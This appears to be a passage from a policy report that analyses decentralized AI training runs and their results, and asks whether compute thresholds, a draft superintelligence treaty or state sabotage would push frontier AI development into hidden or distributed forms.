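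Epoch AI points out that splitting a model across machines becomes more practical as models grow. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the machines have to send but quadruples the calculation they have to do, so they spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes giving each part of a model its own training goal, so that corrections do not have to pass through all the other parts. A small text model trained this way had a prediction error of 1.36, close to the conventional model's 1.32 or so, but that experiment ran on a single graphics chip. A test on three machines over the public internet reduced the error from 5.58 to 1.81, still above the 1.36 reached on one chip. The paper also mentions a 75.8-billion-parameter model, but that test involved running the model, not training it.

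Some kinds of training need little communication between machines. In reinforcement learning, an already trained model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and further training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the time, and separate machines can do this using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. They need to download a new version only occasionally, and they send back text.

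### What the largest runs achieved

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments in the training text). The table uses this estimate for Covenant-72B and for Consilience, a model from the startup Nous Research. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%.

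| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Outside contributors at one time | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | no figure | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | about 60 | no figure |

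INTELLECT-1 showed that training across continents could work, but the model was weak. Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that Alibaba trained at around the same time with a similar amount of computation. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, though Lidin and colleagues tested it before the project was finished.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that decentralized training can produce a good model. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and K2, a centrally trained model with 65 billion parameters. By the estimate above, it used 43% less computation than LLaMA-2-70B and 13% less than K2. But it did worse than both on some other tests. Its chatbot version solved 64% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79% for K2's.

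Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant-72B had newer training data, including a final phase of instructions, code and mathematics, which could have raised its scores and hidden some of the loss in quality from decentralized training. Although it matches a model from 2023, it is not close to the leading models of 2026.

The paper reports that Covenant-72B's chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, supposedly over connections with download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second. But by the paper's compression figures, each contributor's changes took up about 2 gigabytes. Downloading the changes from 19 others at that speed would take about ten minutes, so the contributors probably had faster connections than the paper implies.

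Pluralis-8B, which ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026, is a better test of whether people with smaller machines can take part. It used a total of 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Training continued even though machines disconnected 607 times, or about 18 times a day once the run had opened to the public. After adjusting for the chips' theoretical speed, the network processed text 63% as fast as an ordinary cluster training a similar model.

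Its prediction error was slightly higher than that of a centralized comparison run. Avraham and colleagues gave the comparison model the same compression methods, so the gap measures only the effect of unreliable and unequal machines, not any loss of quality from compression. The comparison covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps.

The contributors were probably not typical home users. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, which is normal for a server but far more than most home computers have, and 22% of the machines used a graphics card made for data centers. Pluralis's own 24 machines in the first and last stages had 30% of the network's theoretical capacity. If its 20 machines in the middle stages were as powerful as those, the company provided about 56% of the total.

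INTELLECT-2 tested decentralized reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect started with an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, and used more than 800 machines to generate answers for its further training. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, and note that this could be due to general problems with this kind of training. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralized setting.

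Some newer projects are still at an early stage. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* is a design for a model with about 658 million parameters for volunteers to train together. The version the project released in 2026 had random parameters and could not yet produce coherent text.

### Could decentralized training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall had recently grown fivefold a year. The decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than those used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

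Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to prevent this, because developers have not yet combined all the available methods. The harder problem is finding enough hardware. The world had at least the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 chips at the time, and the largest data centers held less than 2% of them, but most of the rest belonged to companies with their own uses for them. The largest active decentralized network, which was training Covenant-72B, had about a 300th of the computing speed of a leading data center.

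Epoch AI used two earlier networks to estimate how large decentralized training might become:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computer time to simulate proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4.
- Bitcoin miners have about $30 billion worth of equipment and buildings. The same money could pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

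Folding@home and Bitcoin mining are both loose comparisons for decentralized AI training. Their machines could work independently, unlike those in a training network, and Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's raw speed to AI training. Bitcoin also pays its miners, while a training network needs funding from elsewhere. The most prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, roughly 0.5% of the value of Bitcoin's infrastructure. A training network that grew to the same size might also end up largely in big facilities, as Bitcoin mining has.

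From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs could grow by 50 to 5,000 times and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at 20 times a year, even growth of 5,000 times would take less than three years. By then, the largest centralized runs would have grown almost 100-fold and would still be about 20 times larger than the decentralized ones. Epoch AI's estimate of how much decentralized runs can grow therefore supports its conclusion that they will not catch up this decade better than its estimate of how long rapid growth will last.

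The runs of 2026 also fell behind the trend. Growth of 20 times would have required a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year, about 20 times the computation used for Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B was within the range that Epoch AI had given for existing decentralized runs, and Pluralis-8B used about half as much computation as INTELLECT-1. Pluralis chose a modest size to test its system, so its run does not show the most that such a network could do.

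Meanwhile, centralized clusters kept growing. Covenant-72B used roughly 160 chips at a time, while the clusters Shilov describes have more than 100,000. If the largest training runs grew another fivefold during 2026, they are now about 5,000 times the size of Covenant-72B.

More participants would not automatically close the gap. People tried to join the Pluralis-8B run from 612 internet addresses, but it admitted only 60 machines at a time, and contributors at 404 of those addresses never got in. Pluralis also chose not to add more of its own machines to the slowest stage, because extra copies of that stage would have raised the risk of the copies drifting apart.

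Leading AI companies have little reason to train over the internet while they can build more efficient data centers. They can also adopt any method that makes decentralized training cheaper, as Kryś and colleagues point out, so better methods may help these companies as well as decentralized projects.

### Which projects still depend on a company, a coordinator or a token

Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralized training system as of mid-2025. Prime Intellect, for example, decided who could contribute to INTELLECT-1. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that people could join the company's project only through its own platform, by paying to rent chips that it had selected.

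Nous Research coordinates its training network, Psyche, on the Solana blockchain, according to the company's *Democratizing AI*. This means no single company's server has to organize the work. But participants in the Consilience training run still needed approval.

Covenant-72B had no list of approved contributors. A program called a validator checked whether each contributor's changes improved the model's predictions. If the changes helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that contributor, the validator gave a negative score, since the contributor had probably copied someone else's work. On average, about 24 contributors submitted changes in each round, and the validator accepted changes from 17 of them.

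The run still depended on this validator to choose which changes to use. Contributors exchanged files through storage from a single company, Cloudflare. They received rewards through the Bittensor blockchain, which has its own cryptocurrency, so a fall in its price could drive contributors away, much as a fall in Bitcoin's price leads miners to switch off machines. But every contributor held a full copy of the model, and Covenant AI published intermediate versions as well as the final one, so other people could have continued the training if Covenant AI had closed.

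Pluralis-8B depended more directly on its developer. Only Pluralis's machines ran the first and last stages, so training would have stopped immediately if the company had switched them off. A single service, the Authorizer, controlled which machines could join, assigned them to stages, and issued credentials that they had to renew regularly. If it had failed, machines already in the network could have continued only until their credentials expired.

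In the system Avraham and colleagues describe, each outside contributor had only one of the model's seven stages, so none of them held the complete model. Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and saved copies of the model during training, so the company could have put the whole model together, although Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever holds it.

A group could use the software Pluralis has published to train a model without the Authorizer, but it would need another way to keep out machines that are too slow or that people are using to sabotage the model. OpenBazaar had a similar problem because nobody could ban a seller with fake reviews.

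## Would pressure on AI laboratories decentralize AI development?

Decentralized training already exists, but that doesn't show that AI developers would switch to it under pressure. Gnutella and OpenBazaar also existed when the authorities closed more popular services, and few of the displaced users chose them. The table compares the earlier cases with frontier AI training (the training of the most capable models) on six conditions that seem to have mattered.

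| Condition | File sharing | Darknet drug markets | Crypto trading | Bitcoin mining | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the decentralized form | Low for downloads, high for search | High: hardly any customers | High at first, now low | Low: machines work independently | Very high |
| Need for scarce hardware | None | None | None | High | Very high |
| Need for trust between strangers | Low | High | Low: software completes the swap | Low: anyone can check the work | Moderate: a contributor could sabotage the model |
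| Strength of demand | High until legal services improved | High | High, but varies with prices | Follows Bitcoin's price | Very high, from companies and states |
| Refuge abroad | Some | Some, notably Russia | Many foreign exchanges | The United States and Kazakhstan | Plenty, unless most states join a ban |
| Can people copy the product? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, but running it takes hardware |

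In the earlier cases, people who continued the banned activity usually chose the most convenient option the authorities had left open, which was usually another central operator. Decentralized forms did well where users gave up little by switching, as with BitTorrent downloads and, eventually, decentralized exchanges. Frontier AI is a poor candidate by that standard because it needs even more scarce hardware than Bitcoin mining does, and its chips have to keep exchanging data.

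People can copy AI models, as they can copy shared files. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that models, data and algorithms are easy to share, while chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. A partly successful crackdown therefore achieves less against AI than against drugs. Stopping nine drug dealers in ten removes most of the drugs if nobody replaces the dealers, but if a ban stops nine AI developers in ten, the tenth can still publish a dangerous model that anyone can download. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model does not by itself spread its abilities widely, because running it for many users still takes specialized chips, which are mostly in large clusters.

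### Thresholds, a treaty and sabotage

Most proposals for restraining AI developers target computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the usual reasons: frontier training needs a lot of computing power, outsiders can detect large clusters, and governments can restrict access to chips in a way they cannot restrict data or algorithms.

The mildest form of pressure is a compute threshold that triggers extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order from October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that both systems relied on developers' self-reported figures.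 Neither required anyone to stop training, and the largest decentralized runs so far have used no more than a twentieth of the compute needed to reach the European threshold.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose something much more severe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental tasks. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

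- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- Members restrict research that would make AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify.
- Members put sanctions on countries that try to build superintelligence anyway, and can go on to disrupt their projects.

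Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. The draft would have banned DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have allowed all the decentralized runs described in the previous section only with approval. Each Covenant-72B contributor needed at least eight B200 chips, which have about as much computing power as 18 H100s and would have exceeded the limit for an unmonitored site.

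The research restrictions exist because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in three years, only slightly more than Pluralis-8B used.

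Sabotage is the third kind of pressure. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could then dominate everyone else. They expected states to threaten to disable such a project before it succeeded, with anything from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

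Reporting rules, bans and sabotage give developers different incentives to decentralize. A reporting rule requires some paperwork, which is much less of a burden than splitting a training run across sites. A ban makes the run illegal wherever it takes place. Sabotage gives developers a reason to avoid depending on one large site, even if their own government fully supports them.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centers as long as training is unrestricted. If an international agreement prohibited such runs, they expect violators to train covertly and perhaps spread the work over many sites.

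### Large AI companies

A large company would probably comply with a reporting rule. It has customers, investors and thousands of employees, and training in big data centers is cheaper anyway. Even the policy writer Dean Ball, who believes that compute thresholds will fail, was not especially worried about OpenAI or its main competitors hiding their training in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 article in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

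If their own governments joined a treaty, most of these companies would probably stop frontier training. The draft treaty would let them keep selling their existing models, so they could comply and stay in business. Napster did not have that option, because people used its only product mainly for infringement.

Relocation is the greater risk if only one country acts. Bitcoin miners moved within months, but an AI company would need a host country with access to the newest chips and far more electricity at a single site. Foreign sites also have security risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centers to hurt a rival.

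Even if no company moved, its foreign competitors would carry on, which would be replacement rather than displacement. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. The six-month estimate may now be too long, since the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed models.

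The largest companies have the technical means to train a model secretly across several sites. They already connect their data centers, and Microsoft has signed fiber-optic contracts worth more than $10 billion to do so, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. But the article also cites research finding that only about a dozen companies own data centers with enough computing power for frontier models. A government that suspected a violation would therefore have few companies to investigate.

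A public network is the least attractive option for these companies. It would give them far less computing power than they already own, and if it worked like Covenant-72B's, every contributor would have a copy of the model the companies hoped to sell.

### States

Governments have stronger reasons to continue in secret. A government may believe that its survival depends on AI, and it doesn't have to fear its own police. Scher and colleagues write that the treaty could fail because of secret state projects inside the coalition or because of countries outside it.

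Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if China tried to sabotage American AI projects, the United States might move them to hardened underground data centers or train across scattered sites. But most of its computing power is currently concentrated and easy to attack, and protecting it would take so much time and money that China might catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also think that hardening would make a country much less competitive. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground.

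Delaney gives rough odds of 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone, 60% that China would then use sabotage to delay the American effort by at least six months, and 60% that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The same odds imply about a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage but the United States continues, perhaps by dispersing its AI development. These odds are one person's guesses, but they suggest that the second outcome is a real possibility, though not the most likely one.

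If a state spread its training across several sites, the training would be distributed, but one government would still control every site. It would not need to trust strangers. It would also have little interest in a public network, since it would be racing to have something its rivals lack.

Weaker states might see this differently. Possibly none of them has enough chips to compete alone, and Kryś and colleagues suggest that decentralized methods could let countries train a model together while each keeps its data at home. A treaty led by the two strongest AI powers could give the others a reason to try this, although they would still need to get the chips.

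### Start-ups

Companies such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis already use decentralized training because they cannot afford a frontier cluster, and several of them also want AI to belong to more people. No crackdown drove them to it, so their growth over the next few years will be weak evidence of displacement unless it speeds up after new rules take effect.

The European threshold would not affect these start-ups until their runs became much larger. The draft treaty would affect them immediately, requiring approval for anything like their existing runs and banning any run that used more than about twice the computation of Covenant-72B. The start-ups also have founders, bank accounts and investors, so a court or regulator could stop them much as the courts stopped LimeWire. Most would probably turn to smaller models or close, and a few would look for a country that had not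 signed.

Some companies could publish their software, as Pluralis has, and step back. Other programmers might then carry on, as they did with Gnutella after AOL withdrew it. A ban could turn a network that depends on a company into one with no operator, if enough people with suitable machines wanted to continue.

### Volunteers

Clark (2024), in *Import AI 380*, imagined people pooling their hardware to train models, much as file sharers formed communities around BitTorrent. Joining a public network is the obvious choice for only one of these four groups, the volunteers, because they could not train a large model any other way.

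Contributors' incentives are closer to those on Gnutella than on BitTorrent, though, because anyone can download a published model without having helped to train it. Even a small risk of prosecution therefore gives them a reason to let others do the training. Covenant AI avoided this problem by paying contributors in cryptocurrency, but a ban would make it harder to fund such payments.

Volunteers might also be easier to deter than file sharers. Napster had tens of millions of users, too many to sue one by one, while about 20 contributors at a time trained Covenant-72B. A network of home computers would involve more people, but no such network has come close to frontier scale. Most volunteers would probably quit under a serious ban, leaving a committed minority whose models would be much weaker than what large companies can train now.

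### Further training of open-weight models

All this concerns training a model from scratch. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further with a small fraction of the compute. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the usual estimate. Training it on another 10 billion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/1,500 as much.

The draft treaty has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training, but this example would fall well below that limit, and even below the draft's monitoring threshold. Kryś and colleagues expect such work to suit scattered hardware, but there is still little evidence that a decentralized network can do it well, given INTELLECT-2's disappointing results in later tests.

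A university department or a small company can do small jobs on its own servers without a network, so pressure on large laboratories would more likely lead to fragmentation, with many small operators each adapting a published model. Authorities could shut down any one of them, but there might be thousands.

How much this matters depends on what further training can add to a model. If it mostly adjusts existing abilities, a ban on large training runs would still hold back the most dangerous systems. If it can add major new abilities, people could start from models they have already downloaded, which no treaty can take back. Reinforcement learning has made the second possibility more plausible. Ball noted that OpenAI's first reasoning models, which used it heavily, would probably have fallen outside a California bill meant to cover the next generation of frontier models. The researcher Ege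 Erdil told Transformer that this kind of training was still poorly understood.

Scher and colleagues recognize the problem and want to stop before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Their draft dates from November 2025, and open-weight models are considerably stronger now than they were then.

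### Will rules based on computing power fail?

Ball's case against compute thresholds rests only partly on decentralized training. Computing power gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually catches smaller companies that nobody meant to regulate. If regulators raise the threshold, they miss capable models, because smaller models keep getting better. Ball gives the example of an eight-billion-parameter model that could match GPT-4's results on some major tests 18 months later. Decentralized training adds to these difficulties, and almost everyone in AI research has a reason to improve it. Large companies want to combine their data centers, start-ups and universities want to share chips, and Chinese developers want to make up for export controls.

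Ball concludes that governments that try to control AI may repeat the war on drugs and drive much AI development "into the dark". But online drug sellers mostly stayed on central websites, and they did not need thousands of specialized chips from a few manufacturers. Ball also doubts that AI training will ever run on millions of personal devices. The argument about smaller models is stronger, since it holds even if each developer stays in a single building.

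Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *It's Just Distributed Computing* that what people call AI is a collection of applications that run on a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. He objects to governing AI's capabilities because it would require control over all four, which amounts to "total control of distributed computing". He would regulate particular uses instead.

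The draft treaty supports part of this argument. It starts with chips, but it also has to restrict research, because a limit on hardware alone would lose its effect as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues admit that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and they consider it wrong to monitor those. But the controls they propose for now would exclude most of the world's computers, which are far less powerful than 16 H100s. Mueller's warning will become more accurate if the amount of computation needed keeps shrinking.

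Other researchers think that concentrated hardware will keep these rules workable for some time. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that fears about decentralized training were overstated because few companies can afford the hardware, cloud companies already know who their largest customers are, and the next generation of models will probably need even more chips. Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication methods change how developers can arrange their chips, but not how many they need, so export controls remain relevant. In October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center, which looks for alternatives to concentrated AI, found working alternatives in most parts of the industry, but not in chip manufacturing or frontier-scale training.

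Epoch AI takes a position between the two camps. It doubts that decentralized networks will catch up this decade, but points out that rules for large data centers can control only models too large for those networks to train.

Its forecast also assumes that the largest companies keep growing. A treaty would stop that growth, giving decentralized networks a fixed level to reach. If the largest centralized runs are about 5,000 times the size of Covenant-72B, a network with resources on the scale of Bitcoin's could roughly match them. One the size of Folding@home would be about 120 times too small, but if training became three times as efficient each year, it could produce an equally capable model after a little over four years of such gains. Both calculations assume that the network could get the chips, which the draft treaty would try to prevent. Whether governments track hardware therefore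 matters much more than exactly where they set the threshold.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that thresholds alone leave a gap, which chip tracking and whistleblowing could help narrow.

Some of the proposed tools will not be ready soon. Ansari cites estimates that chips able to measure and report their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough, which means mid-2032 at the earliest if work started now. Requiring such chips would depend on chip manufacturing being concentrated, and it may be less so by then. In the meantime, the draft treaty would rely on human inspectors.

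Investors in decentralized AI are the most confident that it will succeed. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) describes a network of independent contributors as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Brukhman founded CoinFund, which has invested in decentralized AI companies, and would profit if the claim were true or widely believed. The growth of decentralized training runs up to 2025 gave the claim about speed some support, but the 2026 runs fell behind that trend. Brukhman also expects decentralized training to solve a funding problem for open models. If it does, decentralized training would grow even without pressure on the large laboratories.

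### Would fewer but less visible developers be safer?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes deterrence as making an action less attractive by imposing a penalty on it. Deterrence requires a clear red line and a credible threat to respond when someone crosses it. Decentralized training would weaken deterrence if the network really had no operator, because there would be nobody to threaten, even though anyone can watch a public network that is open to new members. Other states can threaten the government behind a secret training project, but only if they know the project exists, and they may not.

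*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) is mainly about what states cannot see. They could miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake ordinary cloud computing for a race to superintelligence and attack it. Arnold expects AI development to be widely decentralized, which would make both mistakes more likely. However, the article describes many laboratories with several sites each, which is closer to what this report calls fragmentation. Intelligence agencies would have more places to watch, but each would still have someone in charge.

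Whether a crackdown reduces the danger depends partly on how much hiding slows developers down. Suppose ten developers work in the open, each with a 5% chance per year of building a dangerous system, and the authorities stop four out of five such systems in time. An average of 10 × 5% × 20% = 0.1 dangerous systems a year get through. Now suppose a crackdown makes seven developers quit and three go into hiding, where the authorities stop only one system in five. If hiding does not slow the three down, the average rises slightly, to 3 × 5% × 80% = 0.12. If hiding cuts each developer's chance to 1%, the average falls to 0.024.

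With these numbers, the crackdown helps if hiding reduces each developer's chance by more than about a sixth. Volunteers and start-ups would almost certainly lose more than that, because decentralized runs are still so small, but a wealthy state with several secret data centers might not. The danger therefore comes less from public networks than from a few governments that secretly continue at nearly full speed.

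The calculation leaves out factors that could change its result. Hidden developers might take fewer precautions, since no regulator, journalist or outside researcher could examine their work. But some people see a benefit in AI spreading more widely, which Kryś and colleagues note could keep a few companies or governments from gaining too much power. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse are good enough.

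Hiding or hardening projects could also make the remaining threats more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking a war.

### Is displacement a reason to hold back?

Reporting rules would hardly decentralize AI development, because complying costs a large company so little that few would rearrange their training to avoid it. Displacement is a greater concern with a ban or a campaign of sabotage. In a related objection to MAIM, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It may therefore prefer to continue and hope that the attack fails.

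Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even against a state that persists. The state has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and by refusing to negotiate it alerts other countries to its intentions. This is an argument about delay, like the best case for closing darknet markets, which is that the closures may have kept any English-language market from growing as large as Hydra. Delay is worth more if people use the time, for example to learn how to make powerful AI safe, and less if the first dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe.

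What governments build now can also make displacement more or less likely. Delaney points out that people who favor deterrence should want data centers in remote places, without the strongest security, so that rivals can see what is happening and interfere without killing anyone. People who would rather win the race should want hardened sites and more investment in distributed training. A government that funds the second approach makes its own projects harder to deter, and rivals can adopt any methods it publishes.

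Holding back would not stop the technology from spreading either. Large companies are developing distributed training because they need electricity, and start-ups are pursuing decentralized training because they lack money. Scher and colleagues argue that delay makes a later agreement harder, since more chips will be in more places. On this view, the possibility of displacement is a reason to act earlier and include more countries. That conclusion depends on the danger being serious and fairly near. Someone who doubts this can reasonably object to inspections and research bans now, especially as Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

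The risk of displacement is greatest when a country acts alone. Its companies might comply, but work could continue in rival countries' large data centers, where its inspectors have no authority. Developers there would have no need to decentralize.
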